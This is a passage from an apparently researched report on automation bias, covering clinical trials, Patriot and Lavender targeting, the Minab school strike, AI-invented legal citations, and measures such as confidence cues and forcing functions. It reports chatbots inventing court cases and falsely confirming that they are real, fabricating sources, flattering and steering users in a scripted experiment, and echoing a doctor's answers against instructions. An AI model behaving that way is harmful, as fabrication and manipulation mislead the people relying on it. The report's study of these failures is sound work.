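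Epocrates, a medical reference service, quotes Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, as saying that the technology "appears safe". The trial makes a large short-term harm unlikely, but its result is compatible with a modest benefit, no effect or a sizeable relative increase in failures. A rough calculation, which assumes two equal groups and ignores differences between clinicians, gives a 95% confidence interval from a failure rate about 0.4 percentage points lower to one 0.8 points higher. Epocrates reports that detecting a modest improvement in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients.

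### Loss of skill

Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of loss of skill in medicine, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). It covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight polyps during colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced.

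Before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The fall could have other causes, because the researchers did not assign procedures to the two periods at random. If doctors tended to use the software on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer of them. The association remained after a statistical adjustment for known differences, but that adjustment can't account for differences that nobody recorded. Seasonal changes are another possible cause.

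Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they were used to a program that marked polyps for them. Testing them again after several weeks without the software would help distinguish the two explanations, since attention should recover faster than a lost skill.

In a separate randomised trial of 685 patients, similar software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A clinic whose software always worked might therefore still find more adenomas, even if its doctors had become worse without it. The loss would matter most when the software failed or a doctor moved to a hospital that didn't have it. The Polish study did not test language models, and it is still unknown whether doctors who use chatbots for diagnosis become worse at diagnosing without them.

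### From experiments to an estimate of harm

The experiments agree that wrong advice can mislead doctors, but most of them used advice that was wrong very often.

| Study | Participants | Material | How often the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Mammograms, simulated AI | 12 of 40 cases |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | Written cases, altered ChatGPT advice | 3 of 6 cases in one group |
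| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 20 residents | Fictional written cases | Half of the assessments |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 family doctors | Simulated patients, real assistant | 51 of 140 assisted consultations |
| Leroy and colleagues | 21 clinicians and trainees | Real records, real software | 10 of 42 assisted decisions |

Since doctors might check a better tool less, the experiments may exaggerate the total damage while underestimating the damage per error.

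Real tools aren't always much better than the simulated ones. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians see one alert at a time, so it was hard for them to notice how often the model was wrong.

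An estimate of harm needs at least three quantities: the chance *e* that the advice is wrong in ordinary use, the chance *s* that wrong advice turns a right decision into a wrong one, and the chance *q* that the wrong decision harms the patient before anyone corrects it. The expected number of patients harmed per 1,000 decisions is

1,000 × *e* × *s* × *q*.

If *e* is 5%, *s* is 17% (the difference in the Spanish consultations) and *q* is 10%, wrong advice would harm about 0.85 patients per 1,000 decisions. The figure would be about 1.8 at the upper end of the confidence interval for *s*, and zero if *s* were zero. Only *s* is based on the experiments, and it would probably differ for another tool or specialty.

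Harm on this scale would be hard to detect in a trial that measured only final outcomes. If 2% of patients normally had a bad outcome, the trial would need roughly 430,000 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an extra 0.85 per 1,000. Good advice would also prevent some harm in the same trial, so the result would show only the net effect.

Measuring the three quantities separately would be more practical. To estimate *e*, independent reviewers could check a random sample of a tool's advice about ordinary patients. To estimate *s*, a clinic could randomly assign clinicians to see or not see the advice, record the advice in both groups, and compare the groups' decisions in cases where it was wrong. To estimate *q*, researchers could then follow the affected patients to find out whether a colleague, a pharmacist or a later test caught the mistake. The study would need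 to last long enough for clinicians to get used to the tool, since they may check its advice less as the months pass.

Legal claims can't replace this work. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have contributed to harm. Claims can reveal serious cases, but they don't show how many decisions involved AI. They also leave out every case in which the patient never learns that the doctor followed bad advice.

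## Evidence from the military, courts and public offices

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery defends an area against missiles and aircraft. Its radar tracks objects, its software labels each one based on features such as speed and flight path, and its crew has very little time to act on the label.

On 23 March a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado jet on its way back to base. The software had labelled the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew believed their battery was under attack. In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported that the crew had about a minute to decide. Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and this crew had trained on generic threats rather than on spotting false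 alarms. If they had held their fire, the software would probably have changed the label as the jet's path changed.

The board also found causes other than trust. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad, the battery lacked some of its communications equipment, and the signal that should have identified the jet as friendly had probably failed.

Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators learned to trust its software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, but Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles in this war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for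 a missile, there would be about four false warnings for every nine real ones. Crews accustomed to exercises full of missiles would have little reason to expect so many false warnings. The task force wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how knowledge of AI relates to reliance on it. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether aircraft in images belonged to their own side or to an enemy. Some then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also measured each person's familiarity with AI, knowledge of it and experience using it.

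People with the least AI background were slightly averse to the AI's advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those with the most. Fernandes and colleagues found only a weak link between technical knowledge of AI and overconfidence, but they tested for a straight-line relationship, and such a test can miss a curve like this.

Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to different levels of AI knowledge, so their experiment can't show that a short course on AI would make a novice more dangerous. People who know a little about AI may simply be more enthusiastic about it than those who know nothing. The participants were also members of the public, and soldiers who identify aircraft for a living may behave differently.

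### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli military system that reportedly scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. It is a kind of classifier, not a chatbot. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from an April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. The officers said the main check was whether the target was a man.

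Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recalls that the same investigation described staff as a "rubber stamp" and put the system's error rate at up to 10%. If that rate holds for the whole list of 37,000 people, as many as 3,700 were on it by mistake. At about 20 seconds per person, one officer could have reviewed the list in about 26 eight-hour days. The type of check matters more than its length. Confirming that the target is a man would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone, so spending two minutes on that check would find hardly any more errors.

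The Israeli military disputes this account. It says it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides agree that the system exists but disagree about what it does and how carefully people reviewed its output. The 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of his own work and may not be typical. The 10% error rate reportedly comes from a manual check of several hundred cases, but nobody has published the sample or the definition of an error.

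It's also hard to tell how many deaths resulted from wrong labels. Abraham's sources described permissive rules on how many civilians a strike on a junior militant could kill. Those rules would have caused many civilian deaths even if Lavender had labelled everyone correctly.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, has identified by name at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although the head of US Central Command testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that an internal military inquiry had preliminarily found that the US was responsible.

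The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), satellite images show that a wall went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. American intelligence databases still listed the building as a military facility, even though the school had its own website.

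The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what follows comes from unnamed officials. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises Bloomberg's report on the inquiry. An intelligence analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a tool not linked to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes much the same finding to the Los Angeles Times.

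Commanders may also have had a more general warning. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the databases contained alerts that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. His sources say that senior commanders bypassed these alerts, and two of the sources give "expediency" as the reason. If the sources are right, the commanders knew that some of the records were unreliable and approved strikes without finding out which ones. Without these alerts, the only warning would have been the 2019 note, which reviewers could have found only by searching a separate tool.

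The pace made such a search less likely. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before the operation, which left only days to assess and approve a list that would normally take far longer. Even if 99.5% of the database's records were correct, about five of 1,000 targets would be wrong.

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target, and Bloomberg's sources say that confidence in it remained high throughout. But these reviewers apparently all started from the same record. If that record is wrong, a lawyer can correctly conclude that a naval facility is a lawful target and still approve a strike on a school. Central Command's civilian-harm team might have asked a different question, but it had shrunk from ten people to one and did not review the site.

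### What part did AI play in Minab?

Central Command used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. Military Times reports that Maven also contains Anthropic's language model Claude, which ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes.

Several accounts blame people for the strike on a school in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites military experts who said that reviewers had little reason to doubt the record unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. Officials also told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause.

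Bloomberg's later report suggests a less direct role for AI. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, this was an unusual omission error, because the staff seem to have trusted Maven to make a check it wasn't meant to make. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

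Reports also differ on whether Maven proposed the target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school. Other summaries of Bloomberg's reporting are more cautious. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Pentagon officials said Maven does not select targets independently. Both could be true, since a system can recommend a target that a person then selects.

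| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The military used AI to process intelligence and prioritise targets in the campaign | Established | Central Command's own statements and several news reports |
| Staff expected Maven to catch outdated records | Alleged | Unnamed officials, through Hindustan Times |
| Maven recommended the school as a target | Alleged | A second-hand account in EconoTimes |
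| Claude ranked this target or drafted its legal justification | Unknown | Military Times describes these functions only in general |
| AI made up the school's military status | No public evidence | Officials attribute the label to an old record |

Maven was about 60% accurate at recognising objects in images, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data from 2024. These figures, often cited since the strike, have little bearing on it because the wrong label seems to have come from a database and not from image recognition.

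AI's largest contribution may have been speed. According to a commentary in Lawfare, AI magnifies old sources of error by increasing the number of targets an operator can engage. That is plausible here, because planners probably could not have prepared so many strikes in days without such a system. But the demand for an overwhelming first day came from the administration. Without Maven, planners might have struck fewer targets and checked each one for longer, or they might still have struck the same naval base first, using the same outdated record.

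A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, because US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly (The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The mission said the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg's sources did not mention this intelligence, at least in the published summaries. The old record and the intelligence about the commander could both have contributed to the strike, but only the unpublished inquiry could settle whether they did. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

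Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World reports that the system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts decide whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more published information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets. Maven still can't correct the authoritative database itself. Some staff had reportedly assumed that Maven already checked for outdated intelligence, so their reliance on it would now be more reasonable. But that reliance could also grow if Maven flags most outdated records. Reviewers may then look less closely at unflagged targets, as the students in Skitka's flight experiment did when their aid gave no alert.

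### How an invented case reaches a judge

Invented citations became a well-known problem for courts with *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case about a passenger allegedly injured by a serving cart on a flight. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and it made several up. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the brief without reading the cases. About two weeks later, the airline's lawyers told the court they could not find the cases.

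The judge ordered LoDuca to supply copies of the cases, and the lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had generated. Schwartz had earlier asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real. The reply was that it was real and was in the standard legal databases, where he could have looked it up in a minute or two.

Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for assistance. The lawyers made matters worse by continuing to defend the cases after the court and their opponents had questioned them.

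The High Court of England and Wales gave a fuller account of the duty to verify in June 2025, when it ruled on two cases together. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a claim against a London council. In *Al-Haroun*, a claim for about £90 million, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The client had done the legal research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it.

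Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave the judgment, reasoned that freely available chatbots can't do reliable legal research, because their answers can be coherent and confident but entirely wrong. Lawyers who use them have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it does when they rely on a trainee's work. She added that guidance alone was not enough, and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical steps to make sure lawyers complied. Penalties range from a public rebuke to contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a referral to the police.

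The duty to check accuracy does not depend on how often a chatbot is wrong. This makes sense for citations because they are quick to check. At two minutes each, confirming that all 45 cases in *Al-Haroun* existed would have taken an hour and a half. Reading them to see whether they supported the argument would have taken much longer, but the duty covers that too.

Judges don't always catch invented cases either. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case in the US state of Georgia, a trial court issued an order that relied on two cases that did not exist. One side's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. It would have stood if the other party had not appealed. The Georgia Court of Appeals threw it out in 2025, found that 11 of the 15 citations in the lawyer's appeal brief were bogus, and fined her $2,500.

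Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It listed more than 500 decisions by the end of 2025 and has kept growing. Charlotin told reporters in 2025 that new cases had risen from about two a week in the spring to two or three a day by the autumn. Many involve people who represent themselves and may not know how to look up a case.

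The database includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, so it leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that a lawyer quietly withdrew. It mostly records non-existent cases and misses many of the subtler errors that legal research tools make, because a real case with a misstated conclusion may look like ordinary bad advocacy.

### A football match that never took place

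In October 2025, a safety committee in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa. The committee relied on a West Midlands Police assessment of the risk of disorder. The assessment mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told a parliamentary committee that the force did not use AI and that the mistake had come from a Google search. In January 2026 he corrected himself and wrote that it had come from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. He retired days later, after the home secretary said she had lost confidence in him.

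As in the Chinese ship case, the finished document didn't show that a chatbot had supplied part of it. Even the head of the force gave Parliament the wrong explanation. Committee members had no way to find out how far to trust the assessment.

The match was only one item in the assessment, and the committee might have imposed the ban without it. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, criticised the force for confirmation bias, finding that it had looked for evidence to support a ban instead of following the evidence. That could explain why nobody checked the match. Someone might have checked a claim that Maccabi's fans had behaved well at West Ham.

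### Advice that matches a prejudice

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people are more likely to follow advice that fits a stereotype, which they call selective adherence. In their experiments in the Netherlands, participants took the role of a school official deciding which of several teachers should lose their job. They saw evaluations of the teachers and a prediction of each teacher's future performance that conflicted with the other evidence. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

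| Experiment | Participants | Followed an algorithm more than an expert? | Followed advice more when it matched a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 citizens | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 citizens | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No clear evidence |

In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher when the teacher's name suggested an ethnic minority background. This happened whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

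Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in the narrow sense that participants did not defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Participants could have followed both too readily and the result would have been the same. The physicians fit this pattern, since their accuracy fell by a similar amount whether the wrong advice came from an AI or a human expert. The comparison is useful for an agency that is replacing expert advice with an algorithm, but it is little help in estimating how many new errors to expect at an agency that had no advice before.

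The third experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. Its risk-scoring algorithm had treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. Civil servants may have been unusually alert to discrimination by algorithms, so their result may not hold in the future, and it doesn't show that officials are generally less prejudiced than other citizens.

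Officials' selective adherence to algorithmic advice can introduce bias, which undermines the common argument that human review can correct a biased algorithm. Suppose an algorithm wrongly flags 100 Dutch-named and 100 Moroccan-named applicants for fraud. If officials overrule 40 of the flags in the first group and 20 in the second, 60 Dutch-named and 80 Moroccan-named applicants still face a false accusation.

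### A corrected government report

In July 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist, including a book, attributed to one of his colleagues, on a subject outside her field. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

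Deloitte issued a corrected version in October and agreed to refund part of its fee. The new version had 127 references, down from 141, and disclosed that the team had used a version of GPT-4o. The government department said that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed.

Removing the false sources may leave the findings intact, but that could be because the authors reached their findings first and added the sources afterwards. If so, it is unclear what the findings were based on. Rudge caught the invented book because he knew the supposed author. An official who did not know the author would have seen an ordinary reference in a report from a large firm.

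### Why some errors come to light

How soon an error comes out depends largely on who can see the document and who gains by finding a mistake in it.

| Case | Who was in a position to find the error | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Opposing lawyers, who were paid to look | About two weeks |
| Deloitte report | Academics who knew the subject | Less than two months |
| West Midlands Police | MPs, inspectors and journalists | About three months until the force admitted that it had used Copilot |
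| Chinese ship | People with access to secret intelligence | Officials found it before the boarding, but the public learned of it months later |
| Minab school | Journalists and satellite analysts, from outside | Days to identify the school, but the official findings were still secret after nine months |

Court filings are easy to check because they are usually public, the cases they cite are in searchable databases, and the other side has a reason to look for errors. Judges then publish their reasons, so researchers can collect the examples. Public administration has no regular opponent checking its work. A welfare claimant or a football supporter may never see the assessment that counted against them, so finding errors depends largely on whether an outsider happens to take an interest.

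Intelligence reports are secret, so the people they concern can't challenge them. The ship's crew could have pointed out that the cargo was harmless, but only after armed men had boarded. Most mistakes probably have less visible results. A false report might only add to a commander's general impression of a country, and then nobody has a particular reason to go back and check it.

Journalists could photograph the ruin left by the Minab strike, but the military's account has still been slow to appear. Cohen reports that investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April. As of early July, commanders had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. A US official told him that the separate investigation had replaced that review and that the delay was due to further questions about failures going back years. Another source said the Pentagon was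 "in damage control". According to Cohen's sources, leaders remembered that a similar review had contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. The head of the agency that wrote that review later lost his job.

In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. They were still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", because a military that doesn't check can't tell whether its tools help.

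Incident counts are not error rates. The number of known cases depends on at least four things:

known cases = *N* × *e* × *f* × *p*

where *N* is the number of AI-assisted documents, *e* the share with a serious error, *f* the chance that someone finds the error, and *p* the chance that it then becomes public. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted documents, 1% contain a serious error, people find half of these, and all of those become public. There would be 500 known cases. Suppose intelligence analysts also write 100,000, 5% contain a serious error, colleagues find a tenth of these, and one in a hundred of those reaches the press. There would be five. The analysts' error rate is five times higher, but the lawyers have a hundred times as many known cases. (All of these numbers are invented.)

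The same problem affects trends. The growth of Charlotin's database could mean that lawyers have become more careless, that more of them use AI, or that judges have learned to look for invented citations. It's probably a mixture of the three, and the count alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

A court could estimate how common false citations are by taking a random sample of filings and checking every citation in them. An intelligence agency could check a random sample of its reports, compare those written with AI to those written without it, and publish only the totals. It would first need to record which reports involved AI. Neither would have to wait for an opponent or a leak to expose errors.

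## Measures that change how people use AI advice

Retrieval and consistency checks reduce the number of errors that reach an operator. Other measures leave the advice as it is and are meant to change how the operator uses it. Each addresses a different possible cause of over-reliance. Confidence cues should help if people can't tell which answers are doubtful, and having people decide before they see the advice should help if the advice stops them from thinking for themselves. Explanations should help if checking is too hard, training if people don't know how the tool fails, and accountability if they have too little at stake.

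A measure can also reduce over-reliance merely by making people reject more advice of every kind. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes a stricter definition of success, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Suppose a measure raises the share of correct decisions by *g* points when the advice is wrong, and lowers it by *l* points when the advice is right. If *e* is the chance that the advice is wrong, and a mistake caused by wrong advice is *k* times as harmful as one caused by ignoring right advice, the measure does more good than harm when

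*e* × *k* × *g* > (1 − *e*) × *l*.

If an AI tool is wrong 10% of the time, and rejecting right advice is as harmful as following wrong advice, then a measure that makes people reject wrong advice nine percentage points more often has no net benefit if it also makes them reject right advice one point more often. The time the measure takes is a further drawback.

### Confidence cues and warnings

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested two cues on 72 physicians who had already been trained to use chatbots. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of these recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for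 each case, a numerical rating with a traffic-light symbol.

Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). In the same team's earlier trial, similar errors had lowered scores by 14 points compared with sound advice, so the cues might recover about half of that loss. That comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT, and the confidence interval includes effects too small to matter much.

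According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determines the colour of the traffic light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it is 100%, and orange otherwise. If the benchmark accuracy were 85%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 55% would give red, while 95%, 95% and 70% would give orange. Only two of the three raters were independent of the adviser, because GPT-5.1 also gave the recommendation.

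Nobody in the trial saw just one of the cues, so the result can't show which of them worked. The two should have different side effects. The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so on its own it can only make people more or less cautious in general, and more cautious people may reject sound advice too. The light changes from case to case, so it could help people choose which recommendations to reject. The cues are also linked, because the benchmark figure sets the light's threshold for red. A trial with four groups (no cue, the figure alone, the light alone, and both) could separate their effects.

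A wrong rating can leave the operator worse off than no rating. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Without ratings, an operator who checks 300 answers at random will check about 30 of the wrong ones. Now suppose a warning light turns red for 70 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. An operator who checks only the red answers makes 160 checks instead of 300 and checks 70 of the wrong ones. But if the light turns red for only 20 of the wrong answers, the operator checks only those 20, compared with about 30 without the light. The light does harm whenever it flags a smaller share of the wrong answers than the operator would have checked without it. The students in Skitka's flight experiment had this problem when their aid gave no warning.

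The trial may overstate how well such ratings work in practice, because the researchers wrote the errors. Models trained on similar text may naturally make many of the same errors, so all three could rate a wrong answer highly. A model's stated confidence can also miss most errors, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did in the test with buried evidence.

A warning can also come from a program that monitors the conversation. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. At scripted points the chatbot flattered them, favoured a brand or steered them in some other way before they had to make a choice. People without warnings followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations, and a briefing beforehand made no significant difference. People who saw a warning as soon as the program detected steering followed 53.7%. Those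 who also had to write a reply to each warning followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either figure.

Four-fifths of the participants never flagged a steered message themselves, and the people who saw the successful warnings did not report being more aware of manipulation. Asking users whether they noticed a problem is therefore a poor way to test a warning. The monitoring program also made errors, agreeing with the script about 80% of the time during the experiment, down from 92% in the test the researchers used to choose it.

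This experiment is more relevant to sales pitches than to false diagnoses, because the advice was manipulative rather than simply false. Nobody who chose the worse hotel had to stay there. Every scored choice came after a scripted attempt to steer the participant, so the results can't show whether the warnings also discouraged people from taking good advice.

The wording of the advice may also matter. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, both groups sent the police more often to African-American or Muslim men. *Just Following AI Orders*, another report on the experiment, explains that people kept their original, unbiased judgement when the algorithm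 only gave a descriptive flag and left them to decide what to do. It is easy to build a classifier that only gives flags, but a chatbot's user can always ask what to do next.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing functions slow people down before they accept an AI's answer, for example by making them commit to their own answer first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

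Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an online experiment in which delaying the AI's advice, or making people act before seeing it, worked better than explanations alone. The analysis covered 199 people who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

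| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions prevented a little under half of the accuracy loss from wrong suggestions. Overall accuracy barely changed, though, so people with forcing functions probably did slightly worse when the AI was right. Based on the figures in the table, they found the right ingredient in about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately.

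A gain of 19 points when the advice is wrong and a loss of 5 when it is right roughly balance if the AI is wrong a quarter of the time. If it were wrong only 2% of the time and people behaved the same way, a mistake caused by following wrong advice would have to be about 13 times as harmful as one caused by ignoring right advice for the two to balance. That may well be true of a cancer diagnosis but is unlikely for routine correspondence, so using a forcing function on every task would probably do more harm than good.

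*An Experimental Comparison* also notes that people often find the most effective forcing functions frustrating or cumbersome. Paid volunteers tolerated them for 15 minutes, but an analyst with a deadline might type anything into the box to see the advice.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared the two orders of work with 70 American doctors. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse a case, compare its analysis with the doctor's and criticise both. One group of 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before writing their own. The other 43 wrote their answers first, then gave them to the AI and could revise them.

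The doctors who decided first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterward. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The 3-point difference between 82% and 85% could easily be due to chance (95% CI −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% CI 1.1 to 16).

This is weaker evidence against deciding first than it appears, because the AI averaged 87% on its own and a doctor who deferred to it would usually have gained. The researchers planted no errors, so their trial shows which order makes better use of good advice but provides little evidence about which protects better against bad advice. Even so, after doctors in the second group consulted the AI, their scores for diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases and rose in 52. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the rise may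 have come from looking at the case twice.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research with the opposite emphasis. Laypeople and physicians who saw the AI's recommendation first deferred to it more, and the effect on physicians was particularly strong when the recommendation came with a language model's explanation. The two findings are compatible, since seeing the advice first may increase deference, which helps when the advice is better than the doctor's own judgment and hurts when it is worse.

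In Everett and colleagues' trial, asking the AI second had an unexpected drawback, because its answers shifted toward the doctor's. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them first, compared with 3% when it was not, even though the model was instructed to disregard them in its own analysis. A doctor could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. It would be better for the doctor to write down an answer, give the AI only the case in a separate conversation, and then compare the two answers.

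Forcing functions, which are meant to make people think about AI advice, don't always improve their judgement. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They were least effective for people who don't enjoy demanding thought. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing functions may have made automation bias worse. A person with no better source of information may use the extra time to find reasons for agreeing with the AI.

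### Explanations

An explanation makes wrong advice easier to reject only if checking the explanation is easier than doing the task. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under that condition. A line drawn through a maze is easy to check because people can see whether it crosses a wall. It is harder to check the claim that a lump looks malignant because its edge is irregular, since judging the edge takes most of the skill needed for the diagnosis. If operators can't check an explanation, they may treat its length or fluency as evidence that the advice is right, as Steyvers and colleagues' participants seem to have done.

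*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments in which an AI suggested a solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary, partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. For tasks like these, withholding part of the solution also withholds some of what people need to check it.

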